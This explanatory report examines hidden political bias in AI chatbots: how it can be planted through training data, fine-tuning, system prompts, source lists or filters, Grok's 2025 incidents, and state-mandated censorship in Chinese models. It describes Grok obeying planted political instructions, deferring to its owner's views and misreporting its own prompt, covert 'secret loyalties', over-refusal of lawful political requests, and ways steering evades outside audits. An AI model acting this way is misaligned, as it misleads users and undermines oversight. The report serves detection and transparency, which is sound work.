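# Hidden political bias in AI systems: how outsiders could detect it and whether transparency would expose it

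## What hidden political bias is and where it can be inserted

*Hidden political bias* is a political lean that someone deliberately put into an AI system and did not disclose. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people ask these chatbots about politics. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible voters in the UK may have used one to inform their vote. Whoever controls a chatbot could use it to favour a party, a leader or a cause without telling anyone.

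### Deliberate, political, undisclosed

All three conditions have to hold. A chatbot that leans left or right only because its training text did has a *slant* (a measured political lean in a system's answers, whatever the cause), but not hidden political bias. If a party offers a campaign chatbot under its own name, the chatbot is biased, but the bias isn't hidden. Some developers also advertise a viewpoint. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of Te Hiku Media's Māori language models, which are trained on text that the Māori community governs, and GPT-NL, whose makers chose its data for a European outlook.

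President Donald Trump drew nearly the same line in July 2025 for the language models that US federal agencies buy. Under his Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. The order's examples are one-sided, since all of them concern race, sex or gender and none comes from the right, but the test as worded would apply to either side.

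Intent is by far the hardest of these conditions to establish from outside. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that true neutrality is impossible, partly because people make countless decisions in designing a system and each one can introduce a bias. A measured slant is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended it. Even a sudden change in behaviour may be unintended. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT without announcing it in advance, and the chatbot began flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

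Google's Gemini image generator, which drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers in February 2024, is harder to classify. In *AI Transparency*, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, describes this as ideological tuning that people noticed only because the pictures contradicted obvious historical facts. The institute's worry is worth taking seriously even if nobody intended those pictures, or if wanting diversity in images isn't a political cause, because a political lean in answers about policy would be harder to notice when it doesn't contradict such facts.

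### From raw text to finished product

Suppose a country will vote in ten weeks on a new tax on large fortunes, and the owner of a popular chatbot wants the tax to fail. Developers make a chatbot in stages, and the owner could bias it against the tax at any stage. An owner who wanted the tax to pass could use the same methods.

**Pretraining data.** In pretraining, developers feed a model an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the *weights*, until it predicts the next fragment of text well. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model, as Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The model's owner could have the data team discard articles that favour wealth taxes and call this a quality filter. Such a filter need not look political. Murray-Rust and colleagues note that the makers of C4, a well-known training set, wanted to remove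 harmful content but also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

People outside the company can also reach this stage by publishing a great deal. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, matched over 3.1 million documents in an open training set, 1.64% of its Chinese-language part, to articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After they further trained a small open model on 6,400 examples of scripted news, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The researchers believe that this influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional, which would make it slant. A campaign could use the same route on purpose by flooding the web with articles against the tax, hoping that developers would collect them.

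Inserting bias through the training data is slow, and with ten weeks to go the owner is probably too late. The data remains as evidence, but few outsiders can read it. Ceron and colleagues could study three model families only because their makers had released the training text. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set they sampled, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.29. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly (r = 0.88) with the stances in the models' answers. This correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the models' stances, and it could arise without anyone planning it.

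**Fine-tuning and human ratings.** *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes how an already trained model behaves. As OpenAI describes it, developers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. Then they have it write responses, score them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. A response can score higher for agreeing with the company's *model specification*, a document stating how the developer wants its model to behave, which some companies call a constitution. Other scores come from paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, who compare two answers and pick the better one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift in their choices can pass into the model.

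The owner could therefore tell the raters to prefer answers that dwell on investors leaving the country, or commission a few hundred sample answers that never mention the referendum. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers that leaned either right or left. The answers were in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians, and the training files passed OpenAI's moderation screening. The model moved in the direction the answers leaned on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, while its score on a school mathematics test changed by no more than about one percentage point.

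This helps the owner because the training file looks innocent, but it also shifts the chatbot's answers on subjects that nobody meant to touch, and a tester who asked about policing might notice. A fine-tuning run that small takes hours, and any business customer with access to a fine-tuning service could do it. Updating a flagship product takes longer, though OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Lin stresses that fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the same numbers that hold its knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core. Nobody can therefore open a file and read off the change.

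The **system prompt** is the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. One sentence would be enough to insert a bias, such as "When asked about the wealth tax, begin with the risk to jobs." Anyone who controls the product's settings could add it, including a firm that has built its chatbot on another company's model. Editing the system prompt is also faster than replacing the model. To curb the flattery in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, while restoring the earlier model took around 24 hours.

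Bias can also depend on where text is placed. *Position is Power* (2025) found that models produced more biased descriptions of people when demographic information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Companies generally keep system prompts private, and most instruct the model to conceal them, but determined users sometimes extract them. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained and compared ChatGPT's prompts from before and after the April reversal. In 2025, users also noticed political instructions in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. But a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so if the owner deletes the sentence the morning after the vote, the only remaining evidence is in company logs and any conversations people saved.

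**Search and source selection.** Many chatbots search the web and write their answers from what they find, so whoever chooses the permitted sources shapes the answers. In August 2025, Truth Social, the social network of Donald Trump's media company, launched a search tool that runs on technology from the AI company Perplexity. Axios, in *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), put the same seven questions to this tool and to Perplexity's public site. Fox News was the most common or the only source in all seven Truth Social answers, and the two products had no sources in common. The launch announcement did not mention any restriction. Perplexity said Truth Social would be responsible for any limit on sources, and Trump's company did not comment. When a writer for the Columbia Journalism Review later asked the tool for news on the Iran war, all ten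 sources were from Fox News.

That looks deliberate, though the company has not confirmed it and most answers were worded similarly on both sites. A one-sided list of sources is not enough to show intent, because *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that the sources of every engine it covered, AI-based or ordinary, leaned left on the queries tested, with no sign that anyone had arranged it. For questions about the wealth tax, the owner could restrict the chatbot to business newspapers within minutes. This would be unusually visible because the links appear beside the answer, but a reader has to compare two products to see what is missing.

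**Output filters.** Separate software can check an answer before the user sees it, and block or replace it. The owner's engineers could add a rule that withholds any answer quoting the finance ministry's revenue forecast. Adding the rule also takes minutes, and users would see odd refusals or answers that vanish. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a refusal comes from a filter or from the model's weights. A model's visible reasoning sometimes provides more evidence. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, found that politically sensitive keywords appeared far more often in the model's visible reasoning than in its final answers, which suggests suppression inside the model as well as outright refusal.

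### Who can look, and how far in

Most people who might notice a hidden lean have only *black-box access*, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers. *Inside access* means they can also examine its weights, internal activity, training data or development records. *Open weights* fall in between. Anyone can download the model's trained parameters, run it and examine it, but the developer may keep the training data and development records private. An *audit* is a structured search for undisclosed behaviour by people who did not build the system.

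| Observer | Usual access | What they could catch in the wealth-tax chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Black-box, one conversation at a time | A crude instruction, a strange refusal, a leaked prompt |
| Journalists | Black-box, plus human sources | A mismatch between two products, or an employee's account |
| Academics | Black-box at scale, and open weights where they exist | A lean across hundreds of paired questions, or a shift that fine-tuning caused |
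| Rival companies | Black-box, with money and expertise | Much the same as academics, with a motive to publicise it and to exaggerate |
| Regulators | Whatever the law or the company allows | Prompts, logs and training records, if they can compel their release |
| Contracted auditors | Whatever inside access the contract grants | Planted training examples, if the contract covers them |

Sources disagree most about regulators' access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes regulators as having partial or full inside access, whereas *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats a regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the company's cooperation to get any more access. Both can be right, because regulators' access depends on the country and its laws.

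Black-box access is better than it sounds for detecting a political lean, but poor for explaining one. A single user would struggle to detect a lean, because each caveat or colder tone is defensible on its own. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that the pattern emerges only when someone compares the answers to many matched questions about opposing sides. Researchers also often query a model directly through a developer connection, without the app's system prompt. In *Value Leakage* (2026), adding the prompt from Anthropic's Claude app cut the measured bias of two Claude models by more than half, so testing a model without that prompt could badly misjudge what the public sees. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes black-box methods as unreliable for finding backdoors,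 which are planted behaviours that stay dormant until a particular cue appears.

Open weights let outsiders work out where in training a lean came from. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used one consumer graphics card to compare seven pretrained models with their finished chat versions. They described disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China after pretraining, but the finished version favoured China at odds of about 18 to one. Six of the seven labs' models shifted in the direction expected from the maker's home country, though with so few labs that could be chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Ceron and colleagues, however, found political stances in most models before any fine-tuning. They measured stances on broad policy issues, from welfare and migration to foreign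 policy, rather than which of two countries a model favours, so the two results may describe different leans. Neither study shows what anyone intended, and downloaded weights reveal nothing about the system prompt, sources or filters in the company's own app.

Access to a developer's internal material could settle whether a bias was intended, because that material would include the instructions to raters and the commissioned examples. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that companies usually grant such access through one-off contracts and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For example, an auditor might clear the wealth-tax chatbot in March, and the owner could add the sentence about jobs in April. Disclosure rules may require even less access. Trump's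 order directs officials to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specification or evaluations, and to avoid demanding the weights where practicable.

Two questions remain, both for Grok's instructions and for the models that researchers have made secretly loyal to a politician. Can people outside a company find a hidden bias, and can they find it before the vote? And does openness deter anyone from planting one? The case for deterrence is that when others can see an owner's prompts, specification and training records, the owner needs more people to keep quiet and risks losing users and staff if one of them speaks up. An owner who develops the system in secret faces much less of that pressure.

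## Grok in 2025: political instructions that users noticed

In 2025, users found political instructions in Grok that are among the best documented in a commercial chatbot. xAI offers Grok as an app and inside X, Elon Musk's social network. Anyone on X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, so many people can see the same odd answer, which makes outside detection easier than with most chatbots. The odd answers in February and May came from a line that someone had added to the system prompt, but those in July probably did not.

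### February: an instruction to ignore critical sources

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February, and within days its answers were embarrassing its owner. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the chatbot named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it put Donald Trump first. xAI quickly added a line to the prompt that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases.

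On 23 February, an X user who posts as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of another line, from the part of the prompt about search results: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Finding it took no special skill. Al-Sibai reports in *Get Grokked* that a user asked Grok 3 who the biggest disinformation spreader on X was and demanded to see its instructions, and Grok's reply included the line.

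Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed the instruction the same day and said that the company had removed it as soon as people pointed it out. Grok 3 was about a week old, so the instruction had affected it for about a week at most. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Babuschkin as saying that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved at any point.

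Babuschkin also argued that the discovery reflected well on xAI, because the company had left its prompts readable and users had read them. This argument has some merit, since if Grok had refused to repeat its instructions, as most chatbots' prompts require, Walls's only evidence might have been a suspiciously favourable answer about Musk. But The Decoder pointed out that Grok's prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction was only meant to stop the text from accidentally appearing in ordinary answers.

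Seven weeks later, Grok gave the favorable answer again, this time without the line in its prompt. On 13 April, The Decoder asked again who spread the most misinformation on X, and both Grok 2 and Grok 3 answered that the largest source was difficult to identify. Rephrasing the question made no difference. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other control outside the prompt, which is plausible because both models' answers had changed in the same way. However, a general effort to make Grok more careful about accusing living people would look the same to outsiders. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that when someone asked xAI to be open about these other controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

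### May: "white genocide" in answers about baseball

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about racially motivated killings of white farmers. Musk had repeatedly amplified the same narrative. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the bot did this even when users asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, what a baseball player had earned, or what had happened in a wrestling match. When users told it that it was off topic, the bot posted an apology and then returned to South Africa.

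Users could see this without comparing hundreds of answers. The Decoder credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, with documenting the behaviour first, on the day it began, and CNBC and Gizmodo soon confirmed it. According to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, it lasted several hours. X then appears to have deleted many of the replies, and much of the remaining public evidence consists of screenshots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also parodied Grok's answers.

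xAI's explanation, dated 16 May, was that an "unauthorized modification" had directed the bot to "provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said that this violated its policies and that whoever did it had circumvented the existing review process. It restored the earlier prompt and promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that no employee could edit them without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

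Grok's own replies were a poor guide to what had happened. In several, it said it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real, but when CNBC asked, it denied that anyone had programmed it to promote the idea. The Decoder reproduced a text that Grok had given one user as its temporary prompt, which included a general instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. Such an instruction might explain why, on 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that someone might have manipulated the number for political reasons. But a language model can invent a convincing prompt, and xAI has never released the altered one from May, whereas Babuschkin had confirmed the exact line that users found in February.

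### Whether to believe in the unauthorised employee

xAI had now blamed an employee acting without approval twice in three months. Some reporters had trouble believing it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had wondered since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with its answers for political reasons. The February line protected Musk and Trump from an accusation, and the May change promoted a story that Musk was already promoting. xAI didn't name anyone in either case. Nor did it explain how one person could get around the review of a prompt that shaped public replies on X. The February account was also a little untidy, because Babuschkin said both that the employee had asked nobody and, in The Decoder's retelling, that reviewers had missed the change before a larger update went out. Those two statements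 can both be true, but they place the failure differently.

But the company reversed each change quickly, and the May edit was so clumsy that it's hard to imagine management approving it. Grok also often contradicted Musk, on subjects including immigration and transgender issues, which one wouldn't expect if he had been steering it carefully all along. Most of these facts could be explained by an employee who tried to please Musk by guessing what he would like, without any order from above. They could also be explained by a manager who gave an order and then denied it. Investigators could probably distinguish between the two explanations using the prompt's edit logs and messages from around that time, but only xAI has them.

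This was hidden political bias even if a rogue employee was responsible, because on both occasions someone deliberately put a political instruction into Grok and users were not told until they complained. If xAI's account is accurate, it is also worrying that a single employee could change what Grok told the public about a president or a supposed genocide without anyone else's approval.

### July: Grok 4 looks up what Musk thinks

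Grok 4 came out in July and showed users a summary of its reasoning and searches as it worked. On 10 July the data scientist Jeremy Howard posted an example in which the model searched for Musk's opinion when asked about Israel and the Palestinians. Other X users had noticed this behavior shortly before. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations in Howard's example concerned Musk's views. TechCrunch then got similar results on immigration and abortion.

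The programmer Simon Willison paid for a Grok account and asked which side the model supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, demanding a one-word answer. On the first attempt, Grok searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel" (Willison, 2025, *Grok*).

To check for a hidden instruction, Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions to its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the prompt called for sources representing all parties on controversial questions. Willison guessed that the model had identified xAI as its developer from the prompt, linked xAI to its owner, Musk, and searched for his opinion when a user asked for its own. The effect of rewording the question supports this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support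 instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments. In another user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements, found none on X, and answered "Palestine". A fixed rule to follow Musk would probably have produced more consistent results.

On 15 July, five days after Howard's post, xAI gave much the same explanation. It said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said so it could align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI", and published the edit.

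On this evidence, the July episode was probably a case of slant, not hidden political bias. But fine-tuning could also have produced Grok 4's habit of searching for Musk's views, and outsiders could not rule that out. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that xAI had not released system cards, the technical documents in which developers describe a model's training data, alignment methods and test results. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) mentions a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which matches Grok 4. The paper cites this as part of its case that secret loyalties, meaning trained tendencies to serve one actor covertly, deserve attention. "Systematically" is a strong word for a habit that changing a pronoun could stop,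 and Grok 4 showed its searches to anyone who expanded the reasoning. The episode does support a narrower worry, that a model can end up deferring to its owner without anyone telling it to.

### What the published prompts let readers check

After the May episode, xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and each edit leaves a public record. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* lists templates for the main chat assistant, the bot on X and features such as search summaries. Anthropic's archive of Claude's prompts goes back to July 2024, so Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) was wrong to call this the first time a leading AI company had made such prompts public. xAI was still ahead of most of its rivals. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI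 companies, found no transparency about the prompts of leading models at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

The record soon helped explain a change in Grok's answers. In June, Grok said that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July the prompt allowed "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed a shift to the right, including an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental". It also reported that an outside expert, Lucas Hansen, traced the shift to the new prompt.

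The New York Times then measured the effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok through its API, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and reporters repeated them with each of the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. This isolates the prompt's effect better than comparing old screenshots would. By the version of 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the May prompt, but under the July prompt it answered that the left had been linked to more violent incidents.

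The answers moved in both directions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. So a line in a prompt can shift a model's politics quickly and with little effort, but not precisely. The reporters also tested a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that the slant in the public product came more from the prompt than from the weights.

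The company hardly concealed this lean. Musk had announced on X that he was going to fix Grok's answers, and anyone could look up the prompts, though a person who just asked Grok about taxes would have learned none of this. Publishing prompts does little to restrain an owner who is happy to be seen changing them. WBUR (2025) gives a plainer example of this openness. Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's known concerns.

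Publishing system prompts restrains an owner who wants to hide its instructions only if the published text is the text in use. Within two months of xAI starting to publish Grok's prompts, there was evidence that this sometimes wasn't the case. In early July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed prompt text that included a line about being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. The omission may have been careless, since xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate this. Automation would prevent honest mistakes, but readers still couldn't confirm that xAI's servers were running the published file.

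Readers can try to extract the prompt from the chatbot and compare it with the published one, but this doesn't always work. A user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the version on xAI's $300-a-month plan, refused to show its instructions. Willison first reported this as a sign of secrecy. He then added that a display fault might have kept the text from appearing, and later that the prompt another user had obtained might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model had found by searching. He concluded that it was impossible to tell. Statistical tests instead use the pattern of answers as evidence, and researchers have run one on Grok 4's prompt.

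The public record also lacks the altered May prompt. When heise read the files that xAI published that month, it found mostly technical instructions and no sign of political influence, which is unsurprising because xAI had already restored the earlier prompt. Without the altered text, outsiders cannot check whether it covered a single topic, as xAI implied, or was a broader instruction that could also explain the Holocaust answers.

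A prompt file also contains nothing about fine-tuning, the instructions to human raters or the choice of training data. If xAI did retrain Grok to go easier on Musk in April, the GitHub record would not show it. Similarly, the New York Times could reconstruct Grok's behaviour only from the prompts it had, so its test results would not show the effect of any line missing from those prompts.

### The evidence up to late 2026

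It is hard to tell whether xAI kept publishing its prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited the company with regularly releasing the full text of the prompts across its Grok products. But Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems. He had followed xAI's GitHub page closely the year before, so he may have thought it had fallen out of date, or he may have left xAI out. The page still existed about a year after xAI created it, but that doesn't show how current its contents were.

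xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model writes and maintains, in October 2025. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that its process for reviewing edits had stopped without any announcement. Grokipedia is a different system from the chatbot's prompts, but the same company let a public check lapse, which gives some reason for caution.

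The most recent measurement of Grok's politics comes from a research team called Convovo. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reported the team's work for Taiwanese readers. On 21 October 2026, the team asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US congressional and governors' races, asking three times per race with web search on and an instruction not to dodge the question. Among answers that picked a candidate from one of the two main parties, Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time (952 of 1,038) and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time (1,082 of 1,111).

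These are large slants in opposite directions, though the percentages leave out refusals, which made up 375 of Grok's 1,437 answers and 313 of GPT's. In a follow-up, the team turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because the team changed two things at once, the follow-up can't show whether Grok's Republican picks came from what it found on the web. The results also can't be applied to the consumer products, because both companies' chat apps refused to answer the same question.

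The researchers used the developer connection and wrote no system prompt of their own, but each request to Grok still carried about 1,240 extra tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), probably several hundred words, that they could not remove. The extra text may only be directions for using the search tool, but the researchers had no way to read it, a year and a half after xAI promised to show the public what it was asking Grok to do.

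### Why these instructions were easy to catch

The three episodes show that people with no special access can find political steering, sometimes within hours. They could do so because each time Grok's visible output revealed it. In February Grok printed the instruction on request, in May it talked about South Africa to people who had asked about baseball, and in July it displayed a search for Musk's posts. Without such signs, detection is much harder. If the May instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, most users would never have seen its effects, and those who did might have attributed the answer to Grok's usual bluntness. The owner in the wealth-tax example would only need to limit the added sentence to questions about the tax to make the steering similarly hard to detect.

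The April change is the closest Grok has come to a subtle case, and outsiders had much less success with it. A journalist noticed it by repeating an old question. Outsiders had no instruction they could screenshot, xAI did not blame a rogue employee, and it remains unclear whether anyone intended the change.

The number of known incidents is also a bad measure of how xAI compares with other companies. Users found the February line partly because Grok would recite its prompt, and reporters could reconstruct the July shift because they had the old prompts. A similar line would have been more likely to go undetected in a chatbot whose maker doesn't publish its prompts. OpenAI and Google have shorter records of this kind of scandal, which isn't good evidence that their chatbots have no such line, though this is no evidence that they do.

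## Chinese language models: political limits required by the state

Outsiders could read some of Grok's political instructions but had to guess who had ordered them. In China, the government publishes its political requirements for AI providers. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August, require providers to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power.

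The state leaves most of the enforcement to companies. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026) that a service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator's staff also audit how often models give "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in the spring and summer of 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that companies such as 360 were blocking political content more accurately.

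BaiChuan changed its training, and 360 changed its filtering. Developers can also fine-tune a model to refuse a question or give the official answer. Whichever method they use, they have a reason to block too much, because a forbidden answer could bring a penalty, while an unnecessary refusal does them little harm.

These limits are deliberate and political, so whether they count as hidden political bias depends on disclosure. Anyone can read the rule, but a foreigner who asks DeepSeek about Taiwan isn't told whether the rule shaped the answer. Someone using another company's app may not know that it runs on a Chinese model. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* exempt organisations that don't offer their AI to the public in mainland China, but foreigners probably encounter the limits anyway because it is easier for a developer to train one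 model for everyone.

### The same request about different countries

If a chatbot refuses to help with a protest in Beijing, it may be because the protest is in China or because the chatbot avoids protests in general. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, separated these two explanations. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent politics, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, in a foreign democracy (with cities such as Washington and Atlanta) and in an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government differed between versions.

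Models from Chinese developers were substantially more likely to refuse the Chinese version. General caution can't explain this, because a merely cautious model would treat all three versions alike. The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found the same priority among China's social media censors, who left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that could lead people to gather. The models were less selective and also refused some requests that involved only criticism.

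The same researchers found much weaker evidence when they compared Chinese models with American ones. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But they compared only eight models, and when they shuffled the country labels at random, a difference at least that large came up about a quarter of the time. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduced the difference to slightly below zero. Comparing a model with itself therefore gives better evidence than comparing one country's models with another's.

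*InfoOps Bench* (2026) made this kind of comparison with newer models. It measured how often 19 models complied with requests involving harmless political claims, and with requests involving criticisms of China found in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of those critical of China. The larger DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance rate was 55 percentage points lower for the critical requests. The drop was less than ten points for ten of the 19 models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the requests critical of China (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%).

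Pan and Xu's study was broader but used older models. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. The questions came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from OpenAI and Meta's Llama family refused more than 2.8% of the time.

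DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu count such answers as a sign of censorship because the answers withhold correct information, but chatbots also invent facts about people nobody wants to censor.

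Counting refusals misses answers that leave something out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* found few outright refusals by DeepSeek-R1. The model dropped sensitive terms that had appeared in its reasoning, and sometimes added phrases typical of official outlets such as People's Daily. Users who see a refusal can look elsewhere, but they have no reason to do so when an answer omits criticism without saying so, which makes such omissions closer to hidden political bias.

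### Training text, language and ordinary caution

Some of these differences could arise even if the state gave developers no instructions. Chinese censors have deleted political material from the web for decades, so the Chinese text used to train a model may contain little about some protests. Chinese companies may also have less money or computing power, or customers who want different things.

Pan and Xu tested several of these explanations. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models, which suggests that the training text is not the main cause. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive political topics, so the Chinese models do not seem to be simply worse or more likely to refuse in general. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals,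 was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect.

ChatGLM is a single model, so the timing could be a coincidence. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. The language test is also imperfect because a model can carry what it learned from Chinese text into its English answers. But Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's pro-China lean appeared only after pretraining, which suggests that fine-tuning matters more than the raw text. A published rule, audits that check for compliance and refusals that single out China make deliberate restriction by far the most likely explanation for most of the gap, though it is harder to say whether any particular answer results from it.

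Western companies also restrict political answers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that, among Western products, Google's Gemini app refused most often, especially about Western politicians. The study also found that Chinese and Russian chatbots left out a lot of information, but it measured omissions against a panel of mostly Western models and warns that this may have exaggerated them. Google itself chose to limit Gemini's political answers, and the refusals were most common for Western politicians, whoever they were, whereas the Chinese limits protect one government.

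### What the US government measured, and why

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, compared how often three DeepSeek models and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic repeated Chinese government talking points. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed "four times as many" inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* says the test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

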